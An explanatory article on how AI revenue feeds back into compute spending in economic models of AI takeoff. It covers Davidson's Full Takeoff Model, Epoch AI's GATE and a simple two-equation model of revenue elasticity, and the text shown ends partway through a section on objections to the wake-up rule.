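# How AI revenue feeds back into compute spending in economic models of AI takeoff

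## What is the revenue-to-compute loop?

The revenue-to-compute loop is a cycle in which AI revenue pays for more computing hardware, which makes AI more capable and more plentiful, which in turn increases revenue. Forecasters study it because AI developers have made much of their progress by using more chips, which are expensive. If AI revenue can fund this expansion, progress could speed up as AI nears human ability. Otherwise, the pace depends on how long outside investors will cover the difference.

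Several economic models of AI include a version of this loop. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses one of them, the Full Takeoff Model, to estimate how quickly AI could go from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organization Epoch AI, builds the loop into a standard account of economic growth.

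Both models start from compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Training is when an AI system learns from data. Inference is the use of the finished system, for instance to answer a question or write a program.

### One dollar through the loop

Suppose an AI company invests a dollar in a data center, which includes chips and the building, cooling, power supply and cabling around them. The dollar may come from a customer, a shareholder or a lender, and the chips cost the same in each case. Accountants call spending on long-lived assets like these capital expenditure, or capex, to distinguish it from running costs such as electricity and salaries.

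Hardware price-performance is how much compute a dollar buys, measured in operations. Epoch's paper calculates this for the Nvidia H100, a common AI training chip. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year, so one dollar buys roughly 10^18 operations a year. That figure applies to someone buying a few chips. Each operation costs more in a large data center because of the cooling and networking, and the price rises further if the whole world tries to buy at once, since chip factories can't expand quickly.

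The company then divides its compute between training and inference. It pays to train a system once, however many copies it makes, but pays for inference every time someone uses the system. In *GATE*, more training compute mainly widens the range of tasks that AI can do, while more inference compute mainly raises the number of "digital workers" doing them. Within limits, using ten to a hundred times more inference compute improves capability about as much as a tenfold larger training run.

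Next, customers pay for the work. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a rough illustration. An AI chip costs about $2 an hour to run, and if it could do the work of a human professional, it might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. With that margin, the company would buy more chips. Doubling its compute would let it run twice as many copies of its AI, and the extra training compute would make each copy better, so revenue could more than double.

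That last step is uncertain. 80,000 Hours reports that the compute of the leading AI companies has been growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Those figures fit the loop, but they don't show that revenue paid for the compute. Outside investors could have bought the chips, and better software could have brought in many of the customers. The price of AI work should also fall as more of it comes onto the market. Eventually, as the same article notes, an extra chip could earn less than it costs.

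Depreciation is the loss of an asset's value as it wears out or becomes outdated. If a company expects a $30,000 chip to last five years, it can record $6,000 of depreciation each year. Part of each year's capital expenditure (capex) therefore replaces old chips, and only the rest adds to the total stock.

A run rate is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. If a company's monthly sales climb steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, its run rate in December is $24 billion, but its revenue for the year is only $18 billion. A fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its yearly revenue, so comparing one company's run rate with another's yearly revenue overstates the first company's relative size.

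### Software, chip design and money

Raw compute leaves out the fact that researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Both models therefore use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. The estimates that Epoch cites suggest that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test halves every 9 to 16 months. Davidson breaks effective compute in the largest training run into three parts:

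effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the three parts are multiplied together, their growth rates add. The revenue-to-compute loop raises the dollars spent. AI can also raise the other two parts, which creates a separate feedback loop for each.

In the software loop, AI does AI research, finding better algorithms and producing better training data. These lead to better AI, which does more research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that this loop will probably start first because the work is entirely virtual. It also has the shortest delay, about three months to train a new leading model.

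In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at semiconductor companies, and better chips then allow better AI. This loop has a delay of many months, because manufacturers have to bring the new technology into their factories and then produce enough of the new chips to matter. The same paper also describes a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build the factories, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Like the revenue loop, this loop increases the number of chips, but it does so by supplying labor rather than money.

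The revenue loop and the first two could each run alone. An AI that could answer customer calls but not write code or design chips could still earn money to buy more chips. A laboratory that sold nothing could still use its AI to improve its software, as long as someone funded the work.

In practice the loops would run at the same time and interact. In *GATE*, for example, a software improvement raises the effective compute of every existing chip, whereas a better chip design improves only the chips people buy afterwards. The gains from chip design therefore depend on spending on new chips.

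A company that spends its doubled revenue on chips already on the market gets about twice the compute, or less if the extra demand raises prices. It gets more only to the extent that some of the money reaches chip designers and they have had time to use it. 80,000 Hours, however, argues that when AI companies double their revenue they can buy chips with more than twice the computing power. It cites the period from 1971 to 2011, when investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold (a little over four doublings) and the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold (about twenty doublings). Each doubling of investment therefore went with nearly five doublings of computing power, which is more than the "five times increase" the article states. Davidson finds about the same ratio, but for spending on hardware research rather than on chips.

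### Takeoff speed and timelines

Forecasters estimate both when AI will reach some level of ability (the timeline) and how fast it will go from partial to full automation (takeoff speed). Davidson measures takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and that organizations could do it within a year if they tried.

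A shorter takeoff can delay full automation. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post introducing his report, Davidson describes experiments with the model in which he held fixed the difficulty of building fully capable AI. Making takeoff two years shorter then delayed full automation by about three years. In a fast takeoff, the early systems are too weak to help much with AI research, so progress before takeoff is slower.

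Davidson's measure also tracks what AI could do rather than what businesses use it for. He guesses that capability would go from 20% to 100% in about three years, but that deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, assuming the AI does what its developers intend. He cites companies' usual slowness in adopting technology, resistance from workers, and caution about handing decisions to machines. This gap matters a lot for the revenue loop because customers pay for the AI they use, so a system capable of trillions of dollars of work could still bring in only a small part of that.

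### Spending on a schedule and spending that responds

In an economic model, AI spending can be exogenous, meaning the modeler sets its path from outside, or endogenous, meaning its path depends on other variables in the model.

The best-known example of exogenous spending is Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated when someone could train "transformative AI" (TAI). She first estimated how much compute the training would need with 2020 algorithms, using six comparisons. Several were biological, such as the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up and the computation of all of evolution. She then estimated when a training run that large would become affordable. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, this second step relies on trends in algorithms, the price of computation and willingness to spend.

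In Cotra's spending schedule, the most expensive training run uses $1 billion of compute in 2025. That figure doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy, then grows with the economy at 3% a year. Davidson estimates that the doubling stops at around $200 billion. Getting there from $1 billion takes between seven and eight doublings, or about fifteen years, so fast growth in spending ends around 2040.

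The spending schedule has a large effect on the rest of the forecast. According to Davidson, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency each double every two and a half years in Bio Anchors. With spending doubling every two years, effective compute in the largest run grows about 2.5-fold a year. Once spending growth slows to 3% a year, effective compute grows about 1.8-fold a year. Rising budgets supply well over a third of the growth (measured in logarithms) before 2040 and about a twentieth afterwards.

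Cotra chose these numbers by considering what companies would pay for a transformative system and what countries had spent on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. But she chose them before the model ran, and nothing in the model can revise them. The 2035 training run would cost the same whether AI had earned nothing by then or a trillion dollars.

The Full Takeoff Model falls in between because Davidson also chose its spending growth rates in advance but has them jump when AI reaches a certain level of ability. In GATE, investment is fully endogenous. A hypothetical planner chooses it each year for the good of the whole economy, so the feedback depends on total economic output rather than AI companies' sales. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes a cycle in which investment increases compute, compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, which frees resources for more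 investment. Epoch AI also warns that the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

Endogenous spending tends to bring forecast dates forward, though it is hard to say by how much. With the same assumptions about how much compute training would need, Davidson's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 2043, against 2053 for Bio Anchors. He attributes the difference to larger maximum spending, AI speeding up its own development, and using very large amounts of inference compute to get more out of weaker systems. The ten-year difference is therefore not the effect of the spending rule alone.

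### What investment can respond to

A modeler who makes spending endogenous still has to decide what it responds to. Spending can depend on past revenue, with companies putting some multiple of what they have earned into new hardware. This multiple, the reinvestment rate, can be more than one if they also borrow or sell shares. Spending can also depend on demonstrated capability, with investors putting in money after seeing what a new system can do, even if it has hardly any customers yet. Davidson mentions both reinvested revenue and impressive demos in a footnote, but says he modeled neither in detail and only estimated the overall growth of investment. In 2023, the blog Astral Codex Ten explained his model to general readers and described only the demos, which excite investors, who then pay for bigger training runs.

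The remaining option is to base compute spending on expected future profit. A chip is then worth buying if the buyer expects it to earn back its price, with interest, before it wears out. Past AI earnings matter only as evidence of future earnings.

Different assumptions about what drives compute spending can produce very different budgets. A hypothetical company with $10 billion of revenue this year would spend $5 billion on compute if it reinvested half of its revenue. If its investors expect $100 billion of revenue in three years, they might fund $40 billion of compute now, a reinvestment rate of four. If spending follows capability, the budget depends on how well the newest system performs, and current revenue hardly matters.

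The three are hard to tell apart in real data. A good quarter gives a company cash and also makes its investors more hopeful, and an impressive demo attracts investment mainly by changing what people expect to earn. They are easiest to distinguish when AI can do valuable work that few businesses have started paying for, which is the situation Davidson's slow deployment would create.

If compute spending depends on current revenue, it grows only as fast as customers' payments, so slow adoption by businesses also slows takeoff. If it depends on expected profit instead, investors can pay for the hardware that full automation needs before partial automation has earned much. Takeoff can then go much faster, or stall if investors lose confidence.

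## How strong must the loop be to sustain itself?

The revenue-to-compute loop could amplify growth that starts elsewhere, for example from cheaper chips, or it could sustain growth on its own. Which it does depends on the revenue elasticity, the percentage rise in AI revenue that follows a 1% rise in effective compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, 10% more effective compute brings in about 5% more revenue. A two-equation model, made for this reference as an illustration, shows why this elasticity matters. It leaves out almost everything except the loop.

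### A two-equation model

Let C be the stock of AI compute, in operations per year, and R the yearly revenue from AI. Companies add to the stock by buying chips, and they lose part of it each year as chips fail:

yearly change in C = p·s·R − δ·C

Companies spend s·R dollars a year on compute, where R is revenue and s is the reinvestment rate, and each dollar buys p operations. Depreciation removes a share δ of the stock each year. The stock of compute in *GATE* follows an equation of the same form, with the planner's investment in place of s·R.

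Revenue depends on effective compute:

R = (S·C)^ε

ε is the revenue elasticity. Software efficiency, S, grows at a rate a, and price-performance, p, grows at a rate h. Both rates are set outside the model and compound continuously, so a rate of 0.3 multiplies a quantity by e^0.3, or about 1.35, in a year, and a rate of 1.1 multiplies it by about three.

Dividing the first equation by C gives the growth rate of compute, p·s·R/C − δ. With s fixed, this stays constant only if p·R grows exactly as fast as C. If g is the growth rate of compute, effective compute grows at a + g and revenue at ε(a + g). Steady growth therefore requires

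g = h + ε(a + g)

and solving for g gives

g = (h + ε·a) / (1 − ε)

As long as ε is below one, compute growth settles at this rate wherever it starts. If compute grows faster than g, the stock grows faster than the spending that adds to it, so growth slows. If compute grows more slowly than g, spending grows faster than the stock, so growth speeds up.

The top of the fraction is the push from better chips and software, and the bottom accounts for the loop. When ε is 0.5, 1% more compute brings in 0.5% more revenue, which buys 0.5% more compute, which brings in 0.25% more revenue, and so on. Including the first 1%, these rounds add up to 2% more compute, so the loop doubles the original push.

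Recent estimates are close to h = 0.3 and a = 1.1. With these values and ε = 0.5, g is 0.85 / 0.5 = 1.7, so compute grows about 5.5-fold a year. Revenue grows only about 4-fold a year because each dollar buys more compute every year. With ε = 0.4, g is about 1.23 and compute grows about 3.4-fold a year.

| Revenue elasticity (ε) | Growth rate of compute (g) | Compute, yearly multiple | Revenue, yearly multiple |
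|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.6 | 2.40 | 11 | 8.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.57 | 35 | 26 |

Small errors in ε matter a lot. An elasticity of 0.45 implies that compute grows 4.2 times a year, and 0.55 implies 7.5 times.

### Why spending a larger share of revenue doesn't speed up growth for long

The reinvestment rate does not appear in the formula for g. It does affect how much compute there is at any moment on the steady path:

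C = (p·s·S^ε / (g + δ))^(1/(1−ε))

Compute is therefore proportional to s^(1/(1−ε)), where s is the share of revenue that companies spend on compute. If companies permanently double that share, they end up with four times as much compute as they would otherwise have had when ε = 0.5, and 3.2 times as much when ε = 0.4.

Growth speeds up at first. Suppose compute is growing at the steady rate of 1.7, δ is 0.3 a year and companies suddenly double s. Compute's growth rate jumps to 3.7, then falls to about 2.1 after one year and about 1.8 after two. The extra spending has bought a bigger stock of chips, but revenue grows only half as fast as effective compute, so the same share of revenue buys a smaller and smaller percentage increase in that stock.

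A fourfold increase is about ten months of growth at a rate of 1.7, so permanently doubling the reinvestment rate would bring every later level of compute forward by only about ten months. To hold growth above g, companies would have to keep raising s, as happens when investors spend further and further ahead of revenue.

### The threshold at one

If chips and software stop improving, h and a are both zero, and the formula gives zero growth for any ε below one. Compute still earns revenue that buys more compute, but each round is smaller than the last, and growth stops when yearly purchases only replace the chips that fail. When ε is below one, the loop multiplies the growth that better chips and software provide, but it can't sustain growth by itself.

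If ε is exactly one, revenue rises in proportion to compute, and successive rounds of reinvestment no longer shrink. With no technical progress, compute grows at the constant rate p·s − δ, so in this case the reinvestment rate affects long-run growth. With technical progress, growth accelerates without limit. At h = 0.3 and a = 1.1, yearly purchases of compute as a share of the existing stock quadruple every year. If ε is above one, the equations give infinite compute at a finite date, provided purchases exceed depreciation at the start. No real economy would reach that point, because spending on compute can't exceed world output.

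Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same three cases in the software loop. If outside inputs such as human labor are held fixed, growth fades when the total elasticity around the loops is below one, stays constant when it is exactly one, and accelerates when it is above one. They point out that elasticities can change, so acceleration at one moment doesn't guarantee acceleration later.

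Their work also shows a weakness of the two-equation model, which treats a as fixed. AI companies use much of their compute for software research, so more compute should mean better software. If every 1% increase in compute eventually raised software efficiency by 0.5%, effective compute would rise by 1.5%, and the loop would sustain itself at an ε of two-thirds instead of one. The threshold of one is therefore too high if the software loop is also running, which is why published measures of loop strength add up the loops.

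### Estimates for chips, software and depreciation

The best-measured number is h. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, covering 24 kinds of chip. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which is a continuous rate of about 0.40 (0.31 to 0.51). The 0.3 in the worked example is closer to the older long-run trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across its whole dataset and every 2.07 years for the chips used in machine learning, or rates of 0.28 and 0.33.

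Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI used the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real workloads may not reach, and left out buildings, cooling and power. If those costs fall more slowly per operation, h is lower than the chip figures alone would give. With ε = 0.5, using h = 0.4 instead of 0.3 raises compute growth from 5.5 to 6.7 times a year.

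There is more disagreement about a. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates of how fast software efficiency improves:

- Ho and colleagues (2024) found a threefold improvement each year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.
- Whitfill and colleagues (2025) found 3.5-fold a year for the whole development process.
- Ho (2026) found tenfold a year for the whole process.
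- Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found 1.5-fold a year in pretraining for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

These run from 0.4 to 2.3 as continuous rates, and the calibration of *GATE* starts from 0.7. With h = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, compute grows by a factor of 3.7 a year if a is 0.7, and by a factor of 18 if a is 2.3.

Part of the disagreement comes from missing data, since companies have published little about the training compute of their models since 2024. The result for small and large models suggests a deeper problem, which is that software progress may depend partly on compute growth because some new algorithms help only at large scale. If so, a slowdown in chip purchases would also reduce *a*, and compute growth would slow by more than the formula implies.

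The evidence on depreciation is thin, but depreciation matters much less. *GATE* uses 30% a year, based on the 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran from 2012 to 2019. Those chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, although many of the replacements lasted longer. Failure is the right measure because an old chip that still works performs as many operations as before, and the model already accounts for better new chips through p. Companies may also retire working chips to free up electricity for newer ones, which would raise δ.

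Depreciation does not affect the steady growth rate. With ε = 0.5, halving δ from 0.3 to 0.15 would raise the compute stock by about 17% at every date, equal to about a month of growth. Depreciation matters much more if investment stops. With no purchases and δ = 0.3, the stock would shrink by about a quarter in a year.

### How little is known about the revenue elasticity

No one seems to have estimated ε directly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can keep expanding compute exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost. Revenue has done so thus far, but the paper calls for more work on how it scales with compute investment. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on how much improvements in AI raise economic output. They also ask for credible estimates of how AI companies' financing costs change as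 their systems improve.

According to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, the company's compute capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025. Over the same period, its revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Both rose about tenfold in two years, so a rough first estimate puts the elasticity at about one, right at the threshold.

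But software also improved during those two years. If software efficiency tripled each year, effective compute rose about 86-fold, and a tenfold rise in revenue implies an ε of about 0.52. If software efficiency rose tenfold each year, ε is about 0.34. Both figures should be somewhat lower, because gigawatts measure electricity and newer chips do more operations per watt.

Even then, the calculation attributes all of OpenAI's sales to effective compute. Some customers probably came because they had heard more about ChatGPT, and others may have switched from competitors, which raises one company's revenue without raising the industry's. Both would make the estimate of ε too high. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. If those experiments lead to products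 that earn money later, the calculation understates ε. Revenue also helps pay for compute, so causation runs in both directions.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has claimed that more compute would have led to faster adoption and more revenue. That would be true of any company turning customers away for lack of chips. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was also raising money at the time and needed to convince investors.

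The industry's growth gives a second rough check. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. With h = 0.4 and a = 1.1, the formula gives that rate when ε is about 0.35. Sales have grown more slowly since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has since grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If growth in the whole stock slowed to that pace, the implied ε would be about 0.26.

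These figures hold only if companies reinvested a constant share of their revenue, which is doubtful because outside investors finance most of AI laboratories' spending. If that share was rising, ε was lower than the check suggests, and the reverse is true if it was falling.

From rough evidence, ε appears to be between a quarter and a half, but this estimate is based on one company and assumes steady growth, which may be wrong. ε is easily the least certain of the four parameters. Researchers disagree widely about the value of a, but they have methods for measuring it, whereas they have not yet agreed on a dataset for ε.

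### What lowers the elasticity

A good place to start is the demand curve, which relates the price of AI work to the amount people buy. Suppose a 1% price cut leads customers to buy η% more (economists call η the price elasticity of demand, here written as a positive number). To sell 1% more work, companies then have to cut the price by about 1/η%. Revenue therefore rises by 1 − 1/η percent, and if companies sell all the work their compute can do, this is the revenue elasticity:

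ε = 1 − 1/η

If η is 2, ε is 0.5. If η is 1, the lower price cancels the extra sales and ε is zero. If η is below 1, more compute means less revenue. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives the same condition from the buyers' side, where total spending on compute rises as AI gets cheaper only if η is greater than 1.

However large η is, 1 − 1/η stays below the threshold of one, so cheaper AI work can't make the loop self-sustaining by itself. Customers' demand for that work at a given price also has to grow as AI improves.

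Modelers have assumed very different values of η. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which projects how much power AI will use, has a baseline of 0.7 and alternatives of 0.2 and 1.2. With demand otherwise unchanged, those values would give an ε of about −0.4, −4 and 0.17, respectively. The projection also assumes that demand for AI computing rises 2.5% for each 1% rise in income, so revenue could grow even where ε is negative. None of these numbers was measured from AI customers' behavior.

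Demand can also saturate because some jobs have a best possible result. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. One reviews the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so once a model always succeeds, this engineer has no reason to pay for a better one. The other wants an agent that can work alone for as long as possible, so a better model is always worth something. Chess is an extreme case of saturation, since a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion and few players would therefore pay more for a stronger program. Getting close to the limit is also hard. In Fogelson and colleagues' idealized calculation, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute.

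Competition makes the problem worse for developers. When customers need only a fixed level of ability, a developer that spent ten times as much on training can charge extra only until cheaper models reach that level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Much of the benefit of extra compute can therefore go to customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that the value to users is well above what AI companies earn.

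Tasks that AI can't do also hold revenue back, because AI's work is often useful only when combined with work that people still do. If AI writes ten times as much code but people still have to test it all, most of the extra code is worth little. *GATE* builds this in by making tasks complements, so having more of one makes the others more valuable. In an example from its documentation, unlimited labor on a third of tasks raises total output only 2.25-fold, and the default setting gives an even smaller gain. If AI earned what its work added to output, that default would put η at about 0.6 for tasks AI already does, at least while AI is a small part of the economy. Each extra 1% of AI work on those tasks would then lower revenue by about 0.65%.

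### What raises it

AI revenue can still grow in such an economy because more effective compute lets AI take on new tasks, which shifts the demand curve outward. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* argues that companies also switch to more complex systems of AI agents when the price falls, and that these systems use more computation for the same job.

In *GATE*, once AI passes a starting point, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. Suppose that share is 25 percentage points, AI does 2% of tasks at the start, and revenue is proportional to the share of tasks AI does. The first tenfold increase takes AI from 2% to 27% of tasks, so revenue rises 13.5-fold and ε is about 1.13, above the threshold. The next takes it from 27% to 52%, so revenue less than doubles and ε drops to about 0.28.

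In this example, the loop sustains itself during only one tenfold increase in effective compute, the one that takes AI from doing almost no tasks to doing a quarter of them. At the steady growth rates calculated for ε = 0.5, a tenfold increase takes about ten months. It would take less time while the loop was accelerating, and more if businesses were slow to start paying for AI's new capabilities.

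## How does the Full Takeoff Model make investment respond to AI?

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, spending grows at rates that Davidson chose in advance, with a jump once AI is capable enough. AI revenue does not enter this investment rule, so the model does not require an estimate of the revenue elasticity.

He chose them when AI was a small industry. In 2022, the largest known training run had cost about $10 million, and he estimated the yearly market for AI chips at around $20 billion. The model is therefore best read as an early attempt to let AI progress change AI spending, using numbers from before the spending boom.

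According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines Cotra's method for forecasting AI with economists' models of automation, such as one by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Epoch AI programmed the model and summarizes 10,000 runs with different parameter values in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### From training compute to automation

Davidson assumes that some amount of effective compute would be enough to train AI that can do every cognitive task. His median guess is 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs 10,000 times less, or 10^32. The model's code uses a formula to set the requirements for other shares, such as about 5 × 10^33 operations for half of all tasks and 5 × 10^30 for 6%. The largest known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24, so even the 6% level required roughly a million times more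 compute.

The Full Takeoff Model automates a task as soon as AI has been trained to do it and there is enough compute to run as many copies as it takes to replace the people doing it. Those workers move to tasks AI can't yet do, so nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything, an assumption Davidson admits is unrealistic.

Automation then raises output. If AI takes over 20% of tasks, the same workers cover the remaining 80%, so each of those tasks gets 25% more labor. If the stock of machines and buildings also grows by 25%, so does output, which adds about $20 trillion a year. Davidson thinks this estimate could be twice the true figure, because much work is partly physical, or half of it, because AI might do its tasks better and in larger amounts than people did.

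AI research speeds up in the same way. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times faster, and automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times faster. He assumes that each time the total research ever done doubles, chip efficiency doubles 5.2 times and software efficiency doubles 1.25 times. The software figure is half of what he got from image recognition data, because he expects slower progress on tasks that nobody has done before. Better chips and software increase the effective size of the next training run, so the next system can do more tasks.

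Everything up to this point could happen with a flat budget. The investment rule adds the money.

### The investment rule

In the "Rising AI investments" section of his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson argues that AI short of full human ability could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while yearly investment in AI was in the tens of billions. He expects the leaders of large technology companies, governments and militaries to notice this difference at some point, which he calls "wake up". In the model, they then increase spending about as fast as they can until it reaches trillions of dollars a year.

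Davidson writes that wake-up happens at the latest when AI is actually producing tens of trillions of dollars of value a year, and probably much earlier, when impressive demos make the potential obvious. According to a critic who went through the program's settings, the default threshold is 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson converts that share into money in a post. Workers earn about half of a world output of roughly $100 trillion, so 6% of their work is worth about $3 trillion a year. He does not seem attached to the exact figure, since elsewhere in the same post he expects investment to grow once AI can readily automate more than about 3%.

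The spending falls into a few categories, each with its own growth rate. The rates below are continuous, like those in the two-equation model, so a rate of 22% multiplies spending by 1.25 in a year, and a rate of 97% multiplies it by 2.6.

| Category | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute worldwide | about 20% | 22% |
| Share of the world's compute in the largest training run | about 55% until 2030, then none | 75% |
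| Spending on the largest training run (the two rows above added together) | about 75% until 2030, then about 20% | 97%, falling to 22% when the share stops rising |
| Hardware research | 4–5% | 17% |
| Software research | 20% | 25% |

The first three "before" rates are inferred from Davidson's rough projection that, by 2030, spending on the graphics chips used for AI would rise about fivefold and spending on the largest training run about 400-fold, to $4 billion. From 2030 until wake-up, he assumes the largest run grows only as fast as the world's compute.

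The 75% in the second row is also uncertain. Davidson uses it in his summary and final tally, but his derivation of the rate gives 110%, or a tenfold increase every two years. He says two tenfold increases in one year are conceivable, and so is one tenfold increase over four years. With 110%, spending on the largest run would grow at 132% a year after wake-up instead of 97%.

Total spending on compute hardly changes pace at wake-up. Davidson thinks that by then buyers will be willing to pay for far more chips than factories can make, so his 22% is an estimate of how fast the world can expand chip production. He based it on three loose comparisons:

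- the revenue growth of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips (14–29% a year)
- the growth of weapons production in the Second World War (mostly 20–45%)
- the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory (14–35%, if the number of factories doubles in that time)

He narrowed each range by judgment and averaged the midpoints. He would be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%, and he describes the section's numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

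The largest training run can grow much faster than chip production because it can take chips from other uses. Davidson's example is a company that buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a system with 100 times more compute than any before it. He assumes that a single run can use at most about 10% of the world's yearly compute, and that at wake-up, training runs will be between ten and a thousand times below that limit.

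Research spending takes longer to affect progress. If yearly spending on chip research starts growing at 17% instead of 5%, the total research ever done, which progress depends on, still grows at only 5% at first, rising to about 8% after five years and about 12% after ten. FLOP per dollar would eventually improve at 88% a year (5.2 × 17%), but Davidson warns that this takes more than ten years, longer than he expects takeoff to last. He also worries that the rule is too cautious here, because it raises only the growth rate of research spending, whereas real investors might also make a large one-time increase.

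After wake-up, spending on the largest training run grows at 97% a year. If FLOP per dollar keeps growing at its recent 25% and software at 31%, effective compute in that run grows at about 153%, or 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about six years to cross the ten-thousandfold gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, even if AI did none of the research. It would take eleven years at the initial growth rate in Bio Anchors, which Davidson puts at 84%.

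### What responds to AI and what doesn't

The wake-up date is endogenous, so faster progress in software or chips brings the 6% threshold forward and the higher spending starts earlier. Davidson sets the growth rates before and after wake-up as inputs. The rates after wake-up stay the same whether AI is doing 7% of tasks or 70%, and however much money it earns.

Davidson replaces the two-equation model's reinvestment term s·R with a schedule that switches once to higher spending, so he needs neither ε nor a reinvestment rate. AI's success can make the switch happen earlier, but each further success doesn't bring in more money the way it would in a true revenue loop.

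Growth in world output also links AI to investment. Davidson gives his growth rates for spending in dollars but sets the limits on spending as shares of world output, so a richer world can spend more before it reaches them. The effect of faster output growth depends heavily on whether the growth rates apply to dollars or to shares. In an ordinary year, when output grows by 3%, a 22% rise in compute spending raises compute's share of output by about 19%. If AI then lifts output growth to 20% and the share keeps rising by 19% a year, compute spending grows by 39% a year, whereas if dollar spending keeps growing by 22%, the share barely rises.

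Davidson's discussion of automation fits the version with shares better. In it, automation speeds up growth in compute spending, but much later than it speeds up chip and software progress. In a simplified version without bottlenecks, AI's contribution to chips and software becomes large relative to that of rising human investment when AI does about 25% of cognitive tasks. Its contribution to compute spending reaches that point at about 45%. So AI's success does raise AI spending, but only weakly at the start of takeoff, when outside money would matter most.

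The model also doesn't tie compute spending to AI revenue. When automation raises world output, more resources become available for compute, regardless of who earned them. An AI developer's budget would grow just as fast if its customers kept all the benefits as if it charged them the full value.

### Firms without a profit motive

A reader asked Davidson whether he had considered how falling prices and unemployment would affect the incentive to keep automating. Davidson answered that the model's measure of output accounts for falling prices. If AI increased the supply of therapy a hundredfold, the price would drop and the value of the therapy industry would rise by much less. But he conceded that leaving out profit incentives was "a significant weakness of the report". He had not modeled firms' reasons for investing in AI research or large training runs at all, whereas some economic models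 have firms invest to maximize their future profits. He added that Epoch AI was working on such a model. In 2025, Epoch AI published *GATE*, which also makes it costly to build up compute quickly.

Davidson wrote that this omission could make his forecast too fast. AI companies might fail to capture the value they create and so be unable to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many investors and governments had recognized AI's potential.

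This would slow progress in the model a lot. Five billion dollars is only slightly more than the $4 billion that Davidson expected the largest run to cost in 2030. If spending stopped growing there, only better chips and software would still increase effective compute, by about 56% a year combined instead of 153%. Crossing the ten-thousandfold gap would then take about 16 years instead of six, before counting AI's help with research.

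The scenario is plausible because cheaper rival models can drive down the price of a given level of AI ability within a year or so. At the wake-up threshold, AI could do about $3 trillion of work a year. If developers captured half of that, they could easily pay for a $5 billion training run. If they captured 1%, the whole industry would earn $30 billion, which several companies would have to split and use to cover their running costs. Spending in the model grows at the same rate in both cases.

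### Objections to the wake-up rule

The most detailed criticism concerns the threshold. The critic who reported the 6% default found that assuming AI is harder to develop can make wake-up happen earlier in the model. If full automation needs a thousand times more compute than Davidson estimated, but his estimate for AI that can do 20% of tasks stays the same, wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier.

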